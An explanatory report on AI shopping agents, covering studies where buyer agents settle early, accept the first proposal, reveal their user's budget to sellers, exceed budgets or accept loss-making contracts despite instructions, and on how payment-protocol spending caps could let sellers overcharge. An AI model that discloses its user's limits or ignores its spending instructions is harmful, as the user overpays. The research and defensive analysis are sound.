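The usual reply is that a platform that cheats its users will lose them. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu note that eBay says it spends time and money detecting fake bids, and that users may easily switch to another site if it fails to protect them. The reply has some force for a marketplace that earns a commission. Suppose a user who stays would buy ten more laptops there at $710 each, earning the marketplace $710 in commission. Helping a seller overcharge her to earn an extra $19 in commission would not be worthwhile if the chance of losing her was more than about 2.7%.

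Buyers who expect cheating may also bid less. Chen and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which bidders knew that sellers could place fake bids. The bidders became so cautious that sellers earned less than they would have if fake bids had been impossible. A platform might therefore earn more by banning fake bids, provided that bidders believed the ban.

But users can only punish what they notice. The buyers in Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu's experiment reacted to a seller's fake bids just as they did to real ones. In Engelberg and Williams's model, eBay made higher profits with shill bidding than without it. Mastro's scheme lasted about seven years, and the auction house closed during a federal investigation.

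The EBlock case also shows that a company may fail to stop the practice even when it wants to. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. EBlock Corporation* (2026), EBlock discovered the fake bids in January 2021, rejected the practice and took steps to end it, but employees it had inherited with the auction site continued it until about February 2022.

Prosecutors could treat the fake bids in both cases as fraud, but a reserve price set at an advertiser's limit involves no fake bidder, and Li and Tang describe reserve prices as common in the industry. An advertiser who dislikes them can move to another platform, but gains little if that platform also asks for the advertiser's target and earns more when the advertiser pays more.

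## Do today's AI agents settle too early, and what does it cost?

Researchers told the AI agents in the following experiments to get the lowest price or the most value for their users, but many accepted mediocre offers. This accidental satisficing has different consequences from satisficing by design. A user who gives her agent a $900 threshold has chosen the number herself, and if the seller believes the agent will stick to it, the threshold may lower the price. A user who asks for the lowest price but has an agent that stops early doesn't know where it will stop. The stopping point may shift with her budget or with the order in which offers arrive, and a seller has no reason to treat it as a commitment.

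### Does a bigger budget make an agent bargain less?

Suppose a laptop has a list price of $900. An agent that always bargains as hard as it can should pay the same whether its budget is $900 or $1,080, but an agent that treats any price within its budget as good enough may pay more with the larger budget.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how budgets affect bargaining by having nine language models haggle over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The oldest model was GPT-3.5, from the first generation of ChatGPT, and the newest were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025.

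The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget, and had instructions to get the lowest possible price. The seller also knew the wholesale price, which another model had estimated, and had instructions not to go below it. The talks ended when the buyer accepted or refused, or after 30 rounds. Zhu and colleagues ran each negotiation with five different budgets. The table shows what those budgets would be for a Toyota Camry, one of the products in their data, with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale price of $21,596.

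| Budget | Amount | Smallest discount in a deal within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times retail | $32,394 | None |
| Retail | $26,995 | None |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 | 10% |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | 20% |
| 0.8 times wholesale | $17,277 | 36% |

With the lowest budget, the right outcome was no deal, since the seller would have lost money on any price the buyer could afford.

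Buyer agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The average discount from the retail price differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the most and least successful budget levels. Agents with plenty of money tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within their budget, which Zhu and colleagues call early settlement.

But the 9 points don't measure how much less the buyers tried, because a low budget forces a large discount in any deal that respects it, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose a buyer bargains the same way whatever its budget, and the seller's final offer for the Camry is equally likely to be anywhere between wholesale and retail. With a retail budget, the buyer accepts every final offer and gets an average discount of 10%. With the halfway budget, it can accept only the lower half of those offers, so its average discount is 15%. That is 5 points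 higher, although the buyer bargained no harder and went without a car half the time. Zhu and colleagues define the discount by the last price proposed, so their average may include some failed talks, which would weaken this effect.

A low budget can also act as a credible limit of the kind Schelling described, which may lower the price without extra effort from the buyer.

The cleaner comparison is between the two largest budgets, since either covers the full retail price. Zhu and colleagues report that discounts shrank as budgets grew and that buyers gave in most readily at these two levels, but the only gap they quantify is the 9 points across all five budgets. Their results therefore support the idea that spare money weakens bargaining, but moving from a retail budget to a larger one could have cost buyers at most 9 points, or $81 on a $900 laptop.

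### Buyers that reveal their budget

Some buyer agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, the clearest sign that a large budget can hurt the buyer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 all did this at least occasionally. The newer OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and the two DeepSeek models did not.

Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that overpayment often began when the seller asked about the budget. The buyer answered, the seller based the price on that number even when it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted without objecting. If a buyer did this with a $1,080 budget for a $900 laptop, its user could overpay by up to $180. A seller who can learn the limit by asking doesn't need to make test offers to find it.

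It is less clear that these buyers disobeyed their instructions. The prompt summary in the paper's main text includes a line telling the buyer not to reveal its budget unless necessary, but the full prompt in the appendix has no such line. Without it, a buyer that answered the question was careless with its user's money but didn't break a rule.

A budget may also influence an agent that keeps it private. In the stroller caddy sale described earlier, Liu and colleagues recorded the buyer's reasoning before its last bid. The buyer noted that it could offer a little less than the list price without exceeding its budget, then raised its bid by about 80%. One conversation doesn't prove that the budget caused the jump, but the buyer did use its budget to judge how much it could offer.

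Some weak models didn't treat the budget as a firm limit. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the smaller Qwen2.5 model agreed to pay more than its budget in 11.8% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4–4.8% for the other models. All of these violations happened when the budget was below the retail price. With a low budget, the same Qwen model also often kept asking for discounts until it ran out of rounds. An agent can therefore settle too early when it has money to spare and still fail to walk away from a product it can't afford.

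### The first proposal usually wins

A buyer can also settle early by not comparing sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages them, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for the one it chooses.

The customers wanted food from Mexican restaurants or work from building contractors. Each asked for one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, so they were supposed to filter the offers and then compare the rest on price.

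The agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times. The preference for first proposals was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. It picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the first proposal every time in some tests. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, a month before the paper, so the problem wasn't limited to old models.

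The strongest models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of where each appeared in the search results. Their choices depended instead on whose proposal arrived first. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer" rather than really comparing offers.

This doesn't show that the accepted offers were worse. If three proposals are equally good, the user loses nothing by taking the first, and saves time. Bansal and colleagues say the businesses were identical in the search-position test, but they don't say whether the competing proposals were identical in the arrival-time test. They also don't separately estimate how much customers lost because agents took the first proposal.

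Their other results suggest that how much customers lose when an agent settles early depends on which businesses it contacts. When the market gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers, even though both favoured early proposals. The few offers they received were all suitable, so customers lost little when an agent took the first.

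Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves and the search returned more results. The table shows how much customers' total gain fell when the number of results rose from 3 to 100.

| Customer's agent | Fall in customers' total gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

Bansal and colleagues suspect that these agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. Most models still contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better choices.

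Most of this 65% fall probably came from agents buying the wrong things, or nothing, rather than paying a little too much. The researchers valued each order at twice its average price, but at zero if it missed any requirement. Suppose a customer values a meal at $20 and the average price is $10. If she pays $11, her gain falls from $10 to $9. If she pays $10 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she asked for, she loses $10. That wrong order lowers the score by $20, as much as overpaying by $1 on 20 correct orders.

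The experiment may understate the effect on prices, because its businesses didn't learn from how the customers' agents behaved. In a real market, sellers who noticed that agents take the first acceptable offer would have less reason to undercut each other. Bansal and colleagues expect these sellers to compete to answer fastest instead.

### Do language models concede too much?

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a program written specifically to bargain. The 216 human participants played a trading game in groups of three, then groups of AI agents played the same games.

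Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents each to everyone. Each player also had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1 per chip. The players took turns proposing swaps, which the other two could accept or decline.

The specialised program was a Bayesian agent, meaning it assigned a probability to each possible value of the other players' chips and updated those probabilities as it learned more. It assumed that the others would accept any swap that left them better off, so when a player declined one, it ruled out every value at which that player would have gained. It then proposed the swap with the highest expected gain, based on how much it would gain and how likely the others were to agree. A seller can use the same reasoning to find a buyer's threshold.

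The Bayesian agents earned the most, although the other players often turned down their proposals. In the simplest version of the game, they achieved 74% of the highest possible total gain. Other players rarely refused the language models' proposals, partly because the models gave so much away. The models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. GPT-4o still earned about as much as the human players, while Gemini 1.5 Pro earned less. Qian and colleagues also tried prompting the models to draft several proposals before choosing one, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

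Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the game suited the Bayesian agents, because the values never changed and no player had a reputation to protect. Each group also contained only one type of player, so the experiment doesn't show how much a Bayesian agent would take from a language model.

The models' main weakness was in the offers they made. Qian and colleagues found that language models made trades that left them without the chips for a better one later only slightly more often than the other players did. The researchers suggest that the models may concede because their training rewards cooperative conversation and cautious answers, or because they have learned to avoid unequal outcomes, but the experiment doesn't test these explanations.

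### Agreements that lose money

Newer models also reach agreement very often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The strongest models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all from late 2025. A seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for $60. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low.

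In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement. Every pair had something to gain from a deal, so the high rate alone isn't a fault. But the weaker models often accepted contracts that would lose them money, despite instructions to reject them.

| Models | Negotiations ending in a loss for one party |
|---|---|
| Flagship models | 0.0% |
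| Middle tier | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 19.2% |

GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, did worst, at 36.2%. In about four fifths of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. A satisficer that works as designed doesn't make this mistake, because its threshold keeps it from paying more than the purchase is worth to the user.

### Can an agent bargain for too long?

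By one measure, the agents in this experiment settled too late. Liang and Xu compared them with the game's equilibrium, in which both sides bargain optimally given what they know. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

Whether this matters depends on how quickly deals lose value. The researchers gave each agent a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value left after each extra round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal worth $100 in the first round is worth $90 in the second and $81 in the third. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth $16 by the third round. On this measure, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the total available gain because of delay, depending on their discount factors.

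Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses. Two programs can exchange three rounds of offers in seconds, so a shopper usually loses nothing by letting her agent continue. The extra rounds may also help. The flagship models took 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9% of the possible gain before discounting, while the weakest models took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%.

Patience also affected who got the gains. Buyers received 70.9% of the surplus when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but 40.2% when those values were reversed. The variables tested explained only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion, or about 14% of the total variation.

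All nine models responded to patience less than theory predicts and settled closer to an even split. Optimal bargaining would have given buyers about 91% of the surplus in the first case and 13% in the second. With the laptop's $400 surplus, an agent with the same tendency would lose its user about $80 when she was in a strong bargaining position and gain her about $108 when she was in a weak one.

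A user might try to exploit this by telling her agent to act more or less patient than she is. Liang and Xu tested this with the other side's discount factor fixed at 0.9. When the buyer lost little by waiting, she earned more on average with five of the nine models if their prompts said she was less patient than she was. This may be because those models closed deals sooner. Sellers in the same position did best with their true discount factor, whichever of the nine models they used. Each agent had the other's discount factor, so these results don't show what would happen if a user gave such an instruction privately.

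### What a weaker agent costs its user

Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of using a weaker buyer by looking at 39 negotiations that every pairing they compared had completed. The seller was DeepSeek-R1, a strong model from January 2025.

| Buyer | Average discount from retail | Extra paid compared with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 5.1% | 1.1% |
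| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 3.1% | About 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | About 2% |

A 2% difference comes to about $18 on a $900 laptop. The average payment in these deals was $1.4 million, so the percentages in the last column mostly reflect a few very expensive purchases.

The seller's model made a bigger difference. DeepSeek-R1 paid 14% less when it bought from GPT-3.5 than when it bought from a copy of itself. Liang and Xu found something similar with two newer OpenAI models. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing.

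| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Upgrading a buyer agent helps the user less when the seller also has a good agent. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, a user who switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 would gain 10.4 percentage points of the surplus, or about $42 on the laptop. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, she would gain only 2.7 points, or about $11. As a seller, GPT-5.2 got more by holding out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini.

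All these negotiations were simulated. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents running on the company's Claude models buy and sell their belongings, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and the agents then negotiated without consulting them.

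Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. People exchanged goods based on only one of them, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less on average than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller. The average price across all runs was about $20, so the extra $2.45 a Haiku buyer paid was about 12% of that price. This percentage is much larger than in the 39 simulated deals, but second-hand prices are more negotiable than retail prices for new products.

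People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A user who sees only the final price is unlikely to realize that her agent could have got a lower one.

Telling the agents to bargain hard made no measurable difference by itself. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay significantly less. Sellers who asked for them received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. This suggests that a specific price target may matter more than a tough manner, although sellers who ask for more may also have better items.

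One buyer's agent publicly announced its user's $100 limit for a bike. In the version of the market where every agent used Opus, the seller's agent responded by asking for only $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. A seller's agent trained to find budgets might have asked for more, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered.

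None of these comparisons measures the full cost of settling early. That would require knowing what the best possible buyer would have paid the same seller, but most of the figures compare one imperfect model with another. If the stronger agent also stops too soon, the gap between the two will be smaller than the user's loss.

### Will better models settle less?

Some of these failures were much rarer in stronger models. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, only the weaker models paid more than the retail price, and a model's bargaining results had a 0.93 correlation with its score on a general test of knowledge. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 also got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. In the experiment by Liang and Xu, the loss-making contracts came almost entirely from the weakest models, mostly from two that couldn't reason at length before answering.

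Other habits persisted in more capable models. The preference for early proposals was as strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as in GPT-4o, and even the flagship models in the supply-chain experiment moved towards an even split. One of them, Qwen3-Max, rarely agreed to a contract that lost money, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and less than 9% when it sold to a copy of itself.

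The newest models in these five studies date from late 2025 and already have successors, so the studies' exact percentages may not apply to current agents. The *Learning to Sell* experiments described earlier included a more recent model, GPT-5.4, as a seller, and it earned less than a much smaller model that had practised selling.

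## Do spending caps in payment mandates become the price?

A user who lets an agent pay on its own will usually give it a spending cap, and she has good reason to set the cap above the price she expects. Suppose she wants a printer and a pack of ink that normally cost $140 together, including delivery. She sets a cap of $200, $60 above the normal price, so that a small price rise won't stop the purchase.

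A seller could charge the full $60 cap if he knew it before he set his price, could charge the buyer more than other customers, and was dealing with an agent that accepts any total it is allowed to pay. Whether he can learn the cap in time depends mostly on how the payment system works.

### Google's payment protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The current version is 0.2, and the sample transactions in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* are dated April 28, 2026.

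AP2 is built on mandates, the signed records of what a user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. If the user is present, she approves the exact order and total, so she doesn't need a cap. If she is away, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a specific order. The user reads them on a screen that no language model controls and signs them, for example with a fingerprint.
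2. The agent contacts a merchant and fills a cart. The merchant signs a quote.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates that tie the user's permission to this quote and state the final amount.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The provider checks the amount against the cap and issues a payment token.
5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandates. The merchant checks the items, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.

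The cap is the `max` value in the open payment mandate's `payment.amount_range` condition. For repeated purchases, a user can also set a total in the same mandate, under `payment.budget`. The standard conditions in the merchant's mandate restrict which shops and items the agent may choose, but they don't include a price limit. An ordinary shop therefore quotes its price before the agent presents the cap to anyone, and never needs to see the cap.

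AP2 did not have this separation at first. *Agents of Commerce* describes the protocol's first version, in which a single "intent mandate" could hold the user's top price along with the size and color of the shoes she wanted.

The separation also has gaps, because AP2 lets one company play several roles. A merchant can be its own payment processor or even the credential provider. In the documentation's example of a purchase made without the user present, the processor checks the payment mandates inside the token, which would show it the cap. A merchant acting as its own processor would see the cap too late to change the signed quote, but could save it for the user's next order.

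The processor doesn't have to see the cap. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the processor to check only that the token is meant for this order, and suggests the closed payment mandate as one form of proof. That mandate contains the $140 total but not the $200 cap. Whether a merchant with its own processor can learn the cap therefore depends on how the credential provider builds the token.

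The agent knows the cap because it drafts the mandates, and AP2 leaves the details of how the agent deals with shops to other protocols. If a seller asks about the budget and the agent answers, as some did in the bargaining experiments described earlier, the signatures and separate mandates don't help.

### OpenAI's protocol and the card networks

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, also puts the price before the cap. According to documentation from Worldpay, another payment company, the agent reads the shop's product feed and opens a checkout session with the merchant. It then sends the payment details to the merchant's payment processor, which returns a token for completing the purchase.

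The spending cap is in a field called `max_amount`, part of an `allowance` that the agent's platform sends with the card details. The payment company Adyen defines `max_amount` as the most that the payment method can be charged. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* has a $100 allowance that works only for one merchant and one checkout session and expires on December 31, 2025.

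OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the token as single-use and limited to the purchase the user approved. If the platform sets `max_amount` to the exact total the user approved, the token does not allow a higher charge. If the platform sets a higher maximum, the merchant's processor will see how much higher, although by then the checkout session already exists.

The card networks are building their own credentials for agents. When Visa announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2026, it outlined spending limits for agents and took responsibility for authorizing their purchases, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that coding agents might eventually buy computing services within limits their users set, but that the companies didn't yet know exactly what users would see.

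ChatGPT Wallet, the first large product to come out of this work, doesn't have a spending cap yet. OpenAI launched it on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Spending limits are planned for later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

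| System | Where the maximum is | Who can read it | When a seller could learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | `max` in `payment.amount_range` or `payment.budget` | Agent, credential provider, card network, sometimes the merchant's processor | After signing the quote |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | `max_amount` in `allowance` | Agent's platform, merchant's processor | After opening the checkout session |
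| ChatGPT Wallet | No cap yet | – | – |
| Walmart Agent Profiles | The customer's Walmart account | Walmart | Before the agent starts shopping |

### When the shop holds the cap

In Walmart's system, unlike the others, the seller stores the cap. On October 21, 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which give each of a customer's AI agents its own profile in her Walmart account. She can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit "such as US$50, US$100 or US$200", according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Walmart compared this to adding an authorized user to a credit card.

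Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* reports that by late November, Walmart had started to introduce the profiles and was about to open its shop to Meta's agent, Muse. Muse can search for products, fill a cart and complete orders if the customer gives permission. Walmart therefore knows the customer's limit while deciding which products and offers to show her agent.

A cap chosen from a short list of round numbers is also easy for an outsider to guess. Suppose every customer picks $50, $100 or $200 as the most her agent can spend on one order. An agent that buys a $140 basket without asking for approval must have the $200 cap. A seller who knows nothing about the customer needs at most two test orders. If an order for $75 goes through without approval, he tries one for $150 to tell whether the cap is $100 or $200. By comparison, finding a threshold in a $400 range to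 within $10 took six offers in the earlier example. A cap of $163 would be harder to guess, but few people would choose it unless the software suggested it.

As of late November 2026, there was no documented case of a seller, including Walmart, raising a price to an agent's cap. Sellers have had few chances to do this. Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026) cites an eMarketer forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026. It also cites a survey by identity company Okta in which 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent buy something without reviewing the purchase first, and 41% said they wouldn't do it at all. The practice would also be hard to notice, because users would see only a total within the limit they had set.

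### Raising the quote

The simplest way for a seller to exploit a spending cap is to charge the full amount. Suppose the cap is $200 and the printer and ink cost the seller $110. He makes $30 at the usual price of $140 and $90 at $200. If a refusal would lose him the sale, he expects to make more by asking $200 when he thinks the chance that the agent accepts is above one third.

If the printer and ink are worth $170 to the user, she loses $30 by paying $200. A threshold below $170 would have prevented this, but AP2 makes thresholds and caps easy to confuse. Its documentation gives two examples of instructions for when the user is absent, buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and spending no more than $1,000 on concert tickets. Both amounts would go into the same `max` field, even though the $100 marks a good price and the $1,000 limits spending.

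Like a firm threshold, a known cap below the usual price can help the user, because the seller may cut the price to make the sale. But a Walmart customer's limit is only the most her agent can spend without asking her, so if a $220 basket is over the limit, a seller might keep it at its usual price and hope she approves it. AP2 also lets a merchant bring the user back to confirm an order, which gives sellers less reason to believe that the user won't pay more than the cap.

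As with thresholds, a shop that posts one price for everyone can't do this, and a buyer that compares shops is safe if another shop sells the basket for $140.

### Filling the room with extras

A shop can leave its advertised prices alone and still bring the total up to the cap. It might add these charges to the $140 basket:

| Charge | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Printer and ink | $140 | $140 |
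| Faster delivery | $12 | $152 |
| Service fee | $18 | $170 |
| Protection plan | $30 | $200 |

An agent that compares advertised prices and then checks only that the total is within the cap would pay any extra charges that fit under it. Under AP2, merchants are expected to offer add-ons and upgrades, and the agent should present these offers to the user. When the user is away, the agent has to judge the offers itself.

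AP2 does block some extras. A user can list the acceptable items and the quantity of each, and the items in the order must then match the list exactly. If she signed for one printer and one pack of ink, a protection plan sold as a third item would make the order invalid. Delivery and service charges don't count as items, so only the cap limits them. In the example, the shop could still charge $170, or $200 if it raised its fees by another $30.

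The list can also hold several alternatives, any of which satisfies the condition. If the user allows either of two printers, one at $100 and one at $150, the two are equally acceptable under the mandate. A shop that wants to sell the more expensive one can put it first or report that the other is out of stock.

Repeated purchases give sellers more room to raise prices under a cap. Suppose a user orders a $40 pack of ink every month and signs a budget of $600 for the year, $120 more than she expects to spend. The `payment.budget` condition restricts only the running total, so on its own it would allow a single payment of $600. She would also need an amount range to limit each payment.

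### An agent that spends up to its cap

A spending cap can raise what the user pays even if no seller knows the cap. An agent that treats "up to $200" as a description of what its user wants may look for a $200 basket. It might choose a $150 printer and a $45 pack of ink over a $140 set. If the $195 set is worth $20 more to the user than the $140 one, she ends up $35 worse off.

This problem is harder to spot in a payment record than an inflated quote, because every shop charged its normal price and the user received a better printer. The earlier experiments give some reason to expect it, since buyer agents tended to get smaller discounts when they had larger budgets. But those agents were bargaining over a given product, so the experiments didn't measure how much an agent upgrades its purchases when its cap rises. A developer could test this by giving many copies of an agent the same shopping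 request with different caps.

None of these outcomes would be a failure under AP2's security rules. The rules are designed for the possibility that an attacker manipulates an agent into a poor purchase, and they rely on the mandate's conditions to limit the damage. A $200 cap limits the user's loss on the order to $200, but still allows them to overpay by $60.

### What published ceilings did in other markets

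The best-known evidence that a ceiling can become the price comes from credit cards. In the 1980s, some US states capped the interest rates that card issuers could charge. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) examined whether issuers used these caps to coordinate. To keep prices high without an explicit agreement, firms need a number that they all expect each other to choose, called a focal point, and a legal maximum can provide one.

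Knittel and Stango distinguished ceilings that held rates down from ceilings above what issuers would have charged if they had competed. They found that in the early 1980s, issuers often colluded tacitly to charge the ceiling rate when it was above the competitive rate. By the end of the decade, the market had become more national and this collusion was harder to sustain.

Sellers are less likely to coordinate around a spending cap than around a legal ceiling. All the issuers in a state faced the same limit on the same kind of product, while agents' caps vary between users and cover all kinds of baskets. A $200 cap doesn't help sellers coordinate on a price for a $12 pack of paper. Popular default caps could make coordination more likely. If most agents could spend $100 without approval, sellers of products that now cost $85 or $90 might all settle on $99 without knowing any individual user's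 cap.

Publishing a buyer's figures can also lower prices, as it did in government purchasing. *The Impact of Public Information on Bidding in Highway Procurement Auctions* (De Silva, Dunne, Kankanamge and Kosmopoulou, 2008) compares bids for road projects in Oklahoma, which began releasing its internal cost estimates, with bids in Texas, which had released such estimates all along. After Oklahoma's change, average bids there fell relative to those in Texas, and they fell most for projects whose costs were especially uncertain.

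This result doesn't carry over easily to buying a printer. Builders can use a cost estimate to help judge how expensive a job will be, so they need less of a margin for unexpected costs. A shop already knows what its printers cost, and it learns from a user's cap only how much she can pay. Oklahoma also published an estimate, not a maximum price.

Competition can keep a disclosed spending cap from affecting the price. If three shops with costs of $110, $120 and $130 undercut each other for the user's order, the shop with the lowest cost wins at about $120, even if she has published her $200 cap. If only one shop is bidding, publishing the cap could cost her $60.

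### Keeping the cap away from the seller

The most direct remedy is to let only the card issuer or the user's wallet check the cap. AP2 already allows something close to this: the credential provider can check the open mandate and pass on a token that shows only the final amount. This works only if the provider is independent of the shop, which is not the case in Walmart's current arrangement. A Walmart customer could still set her in-store limit to require approval and keep any automatic limit with her bank, if the bank offered one.

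An agent that knows the cap might treat it as a target or reveal it, even if the cap is hidden from the seller. A developer could withhold the cap from the language model and have ordinary software compare the total with it before signing. AP2's documentation suggests a similar check on the agent's signature, in which fixed code verifies each closed mandate.

A seller can also search for a hidden cap by watching which payments fail. If a $220 order fails and a $200 order goes through, he knows the cap is between those amounts. The wallet could prevent this by sending the user an approval request after the first failure, instead of letting the agent try a lower total. Wolf Ruzicka, an executive at the payments company Unlimit, told The Paypers that purchases outside a mandate's limits could require renewed human approval. He presented this as protection against unauthorized spending, but it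 would also make guessing slower and more visible. The user would have to see the failed amount, or she might approve $220 without realizing the seller was testing her cap.

### Showing the cap only after the quote

AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol already follow this order, which protects the user when they buy only once and the shop keeps its word. The merchant can't change the price in a signed quote without issuing a new quote. AP2 ties each closed mandate to a specific quote, so a mandate for the $140 order can't be used for a $200 order.

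A merchant that processes its own payments could still read the cap, reject the $140 order, and offer the same basket for $200. The agent would have to sign again, and an agent that only checks the cap would sign. A better agent would keep the first quote and refuse to pay the same shop more for the same items without a reason, such as a change of delivery address. The signed quotes and receipts would also give the user evidence if she complained.

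The right order of events doesn't fully protect returning customers, because a shop may learn the cap during the first purchase and remember it at the second. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. But a shop that remembers a $200 cap can still use it if the next mandate has the same cap. The user's software could calculate a new cap for each purchase. If other shops charge $140 and the user allows 10% extra, the cap is $154, so she can overpay by at most $14.

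### A separate target, and limits on each item

A user can also give her agent two numbers, for example "aim for $140 and never spend more than $200". The agent is then less likely to mistake the cap for the price she wants. If the total is $170, it can look for a cheaper shop and check with her if it doesn't find one. Anthropic's market experiment suggested that a specific number may work better than a general request to be tough.

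AP2 has no standard field for a target price. Developers can define new conditions, but a company that checks a mandate must reject any condition it doesn't recognize, so adding a target could make a user's payments fail. Keeping the target in the agent's private instructions is safer because no payment company needs to read it there. But the wallet enforces only the cap, so the user must rely entirely on the agent to follow the target.

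Limits on individual items leave less room for overcharging than a single cap. Suppose the usual price is $100 for the printer and $40 for the ink, and the user allows 10% extra on each. The limits are then $110 and $44, or $154 together. With another $6 for fees, she can pay at most $160, compared with $200 under the single cap. A shop also can't discount the printer to make room for overpriced ink.

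Item limits are difficult to enforce without showing them to the merchant. Under AP2, the merchant checks the items and the credential provider checks the total. If the limits go into the checkout mandate, the merchant sees the $110 and $44 limits and can set its prices to match them on the next order. If they go into the payment mandate, the merchant doesn't see them, but the credential provider would need a list of what the user is buying, which AP2 withholds from it to protect the user's privacy. The agent's own software could check the limits before it signs, without revealing them to either company, but nobody else could confirm that it had checked them.

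## Does randomising the threshold protect the buyer?

A seller who has learned that an agent accepts $900 will charge it $900. One defence is for the agent to draw a new threshold at random for every purchase, so that the seller has no fixed number to learn. Suppose again that the laptop costs the seller $600, is worth $1,000 to the user, and isn't available anywhere else. The agent's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from $600 to $1,000. The seller knows this but can't see the draw, and he can make only one offer.

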